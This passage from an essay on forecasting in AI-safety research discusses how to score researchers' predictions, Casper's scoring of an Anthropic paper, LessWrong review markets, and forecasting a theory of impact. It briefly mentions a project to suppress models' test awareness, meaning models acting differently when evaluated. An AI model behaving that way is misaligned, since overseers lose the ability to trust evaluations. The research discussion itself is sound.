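Rewarding low scores would also discourage good experiments. A researcher often learns most from an experiment that could go either way, but an honest forecast of 50% adds 0.25 to her total. Repeating a result she is 95% sure of adds only about 0.05 on average. Her colleague can avoid both problems by answering the same questions himself and comparing their scores. If he answered 50% to every question in her first list, he would score 0.25, however hard the questions were, compared with her 0.158. They would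 still need many more than five questions.

She also has some control over the outcome. If she forecasts that her pattern will predict backtracking with 80% accuracy, she can keep adjusting the method until it does, or give up early if she forecast failure. Several of Turner's questions asked what his team would conclude, and one reader declined to give probabilities for those, answering "conclude what you want". The researcher's forecasts of other people's experiments are therefore better evidence, and this is a reason to keep a written record of the exercises that Olah and Nanda recommend. She could forecast the testing project's results while someone on that project forecasts hers.

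A harder problem is that a person can predict a result without knowing whether it matters. Casper's forecasts came true, but he thought the Anthropic paper disappointing. To express this, he gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and subtracted *p* points for each thing it didn't, where *p* was the probability he had assigned to it. The total was −0.74. Since the paper did three of the ten things, his probabilities must have added up to 3.74, so he had expected slightly more than he got. In *EIS XIII* he complained that Anthropic still hadn't shown that its methods were competitive at practical tasks. A commenter replied that it was important to know whether the methods worked on larger models at all. The two could have agreed about all ten predictions and still disagreed about whether the work was worth doing.

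### Forecasting what will matter

The backtracking researcher could try to forecast importance more directly. She might give a 30% chance that two teams she has never worked with will be using her method by the end of next year. LessWrong has tried something similar. Its users review older posts each year and pick about fifty of the best, and the site shows a prediction market's estimate of the chance that a newer post will be picked. The market for scasper's post on the Anthropic paper put that chance at 17%. The hope is that the review measures lasting value better than a post's initial votes do, and that accurate markets would give writers an earlier estimate of that value.

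A researcher's forecasts of which problems and methods others will take up can be clearly checked on a set date, but they test whether she can predict her colleagues' taste. She could do well by following fashion or, if she were famous, by recommending her own method. A problem that Wei Dai would call illegible would get a low forecast because few people will work on it, even if it is important. Other teams might also use her method to make models reason better, which would count as a success but do nothing for safety.

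She can also forecast the steps in a theory of impact. For the testing project, she can give a probability that suppressing test awareness will still work on the next generation of models, and a developer's release will show whether it does, perhaps within a year. Her colleague can then learn whether she is good at judging the kind of step her projects depend on.

Her colleague can test her reasons in a similar way. *Predictive Credit* (2026) measures how much an AI agent's explanation improves forecasts of an experiment's result. He could show ten people her plots and another ten the plots with her explanation, then ask her and both groups to predict what the next experiment will find. If the second group forecasts better than the first, her explanation conveys something useful. If she forecasts better than both groups, she may know something about the plots that her explanation left out.

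The later steps are much harder to score. Developers may have to decide only a few times whether to hold back a model that does badly, and a company may not say why it delayed a release. The most important forecast on her list could be whether the method will work on a model far more capable than today's, but that model may already be in use by the time anyone can score the forecast.
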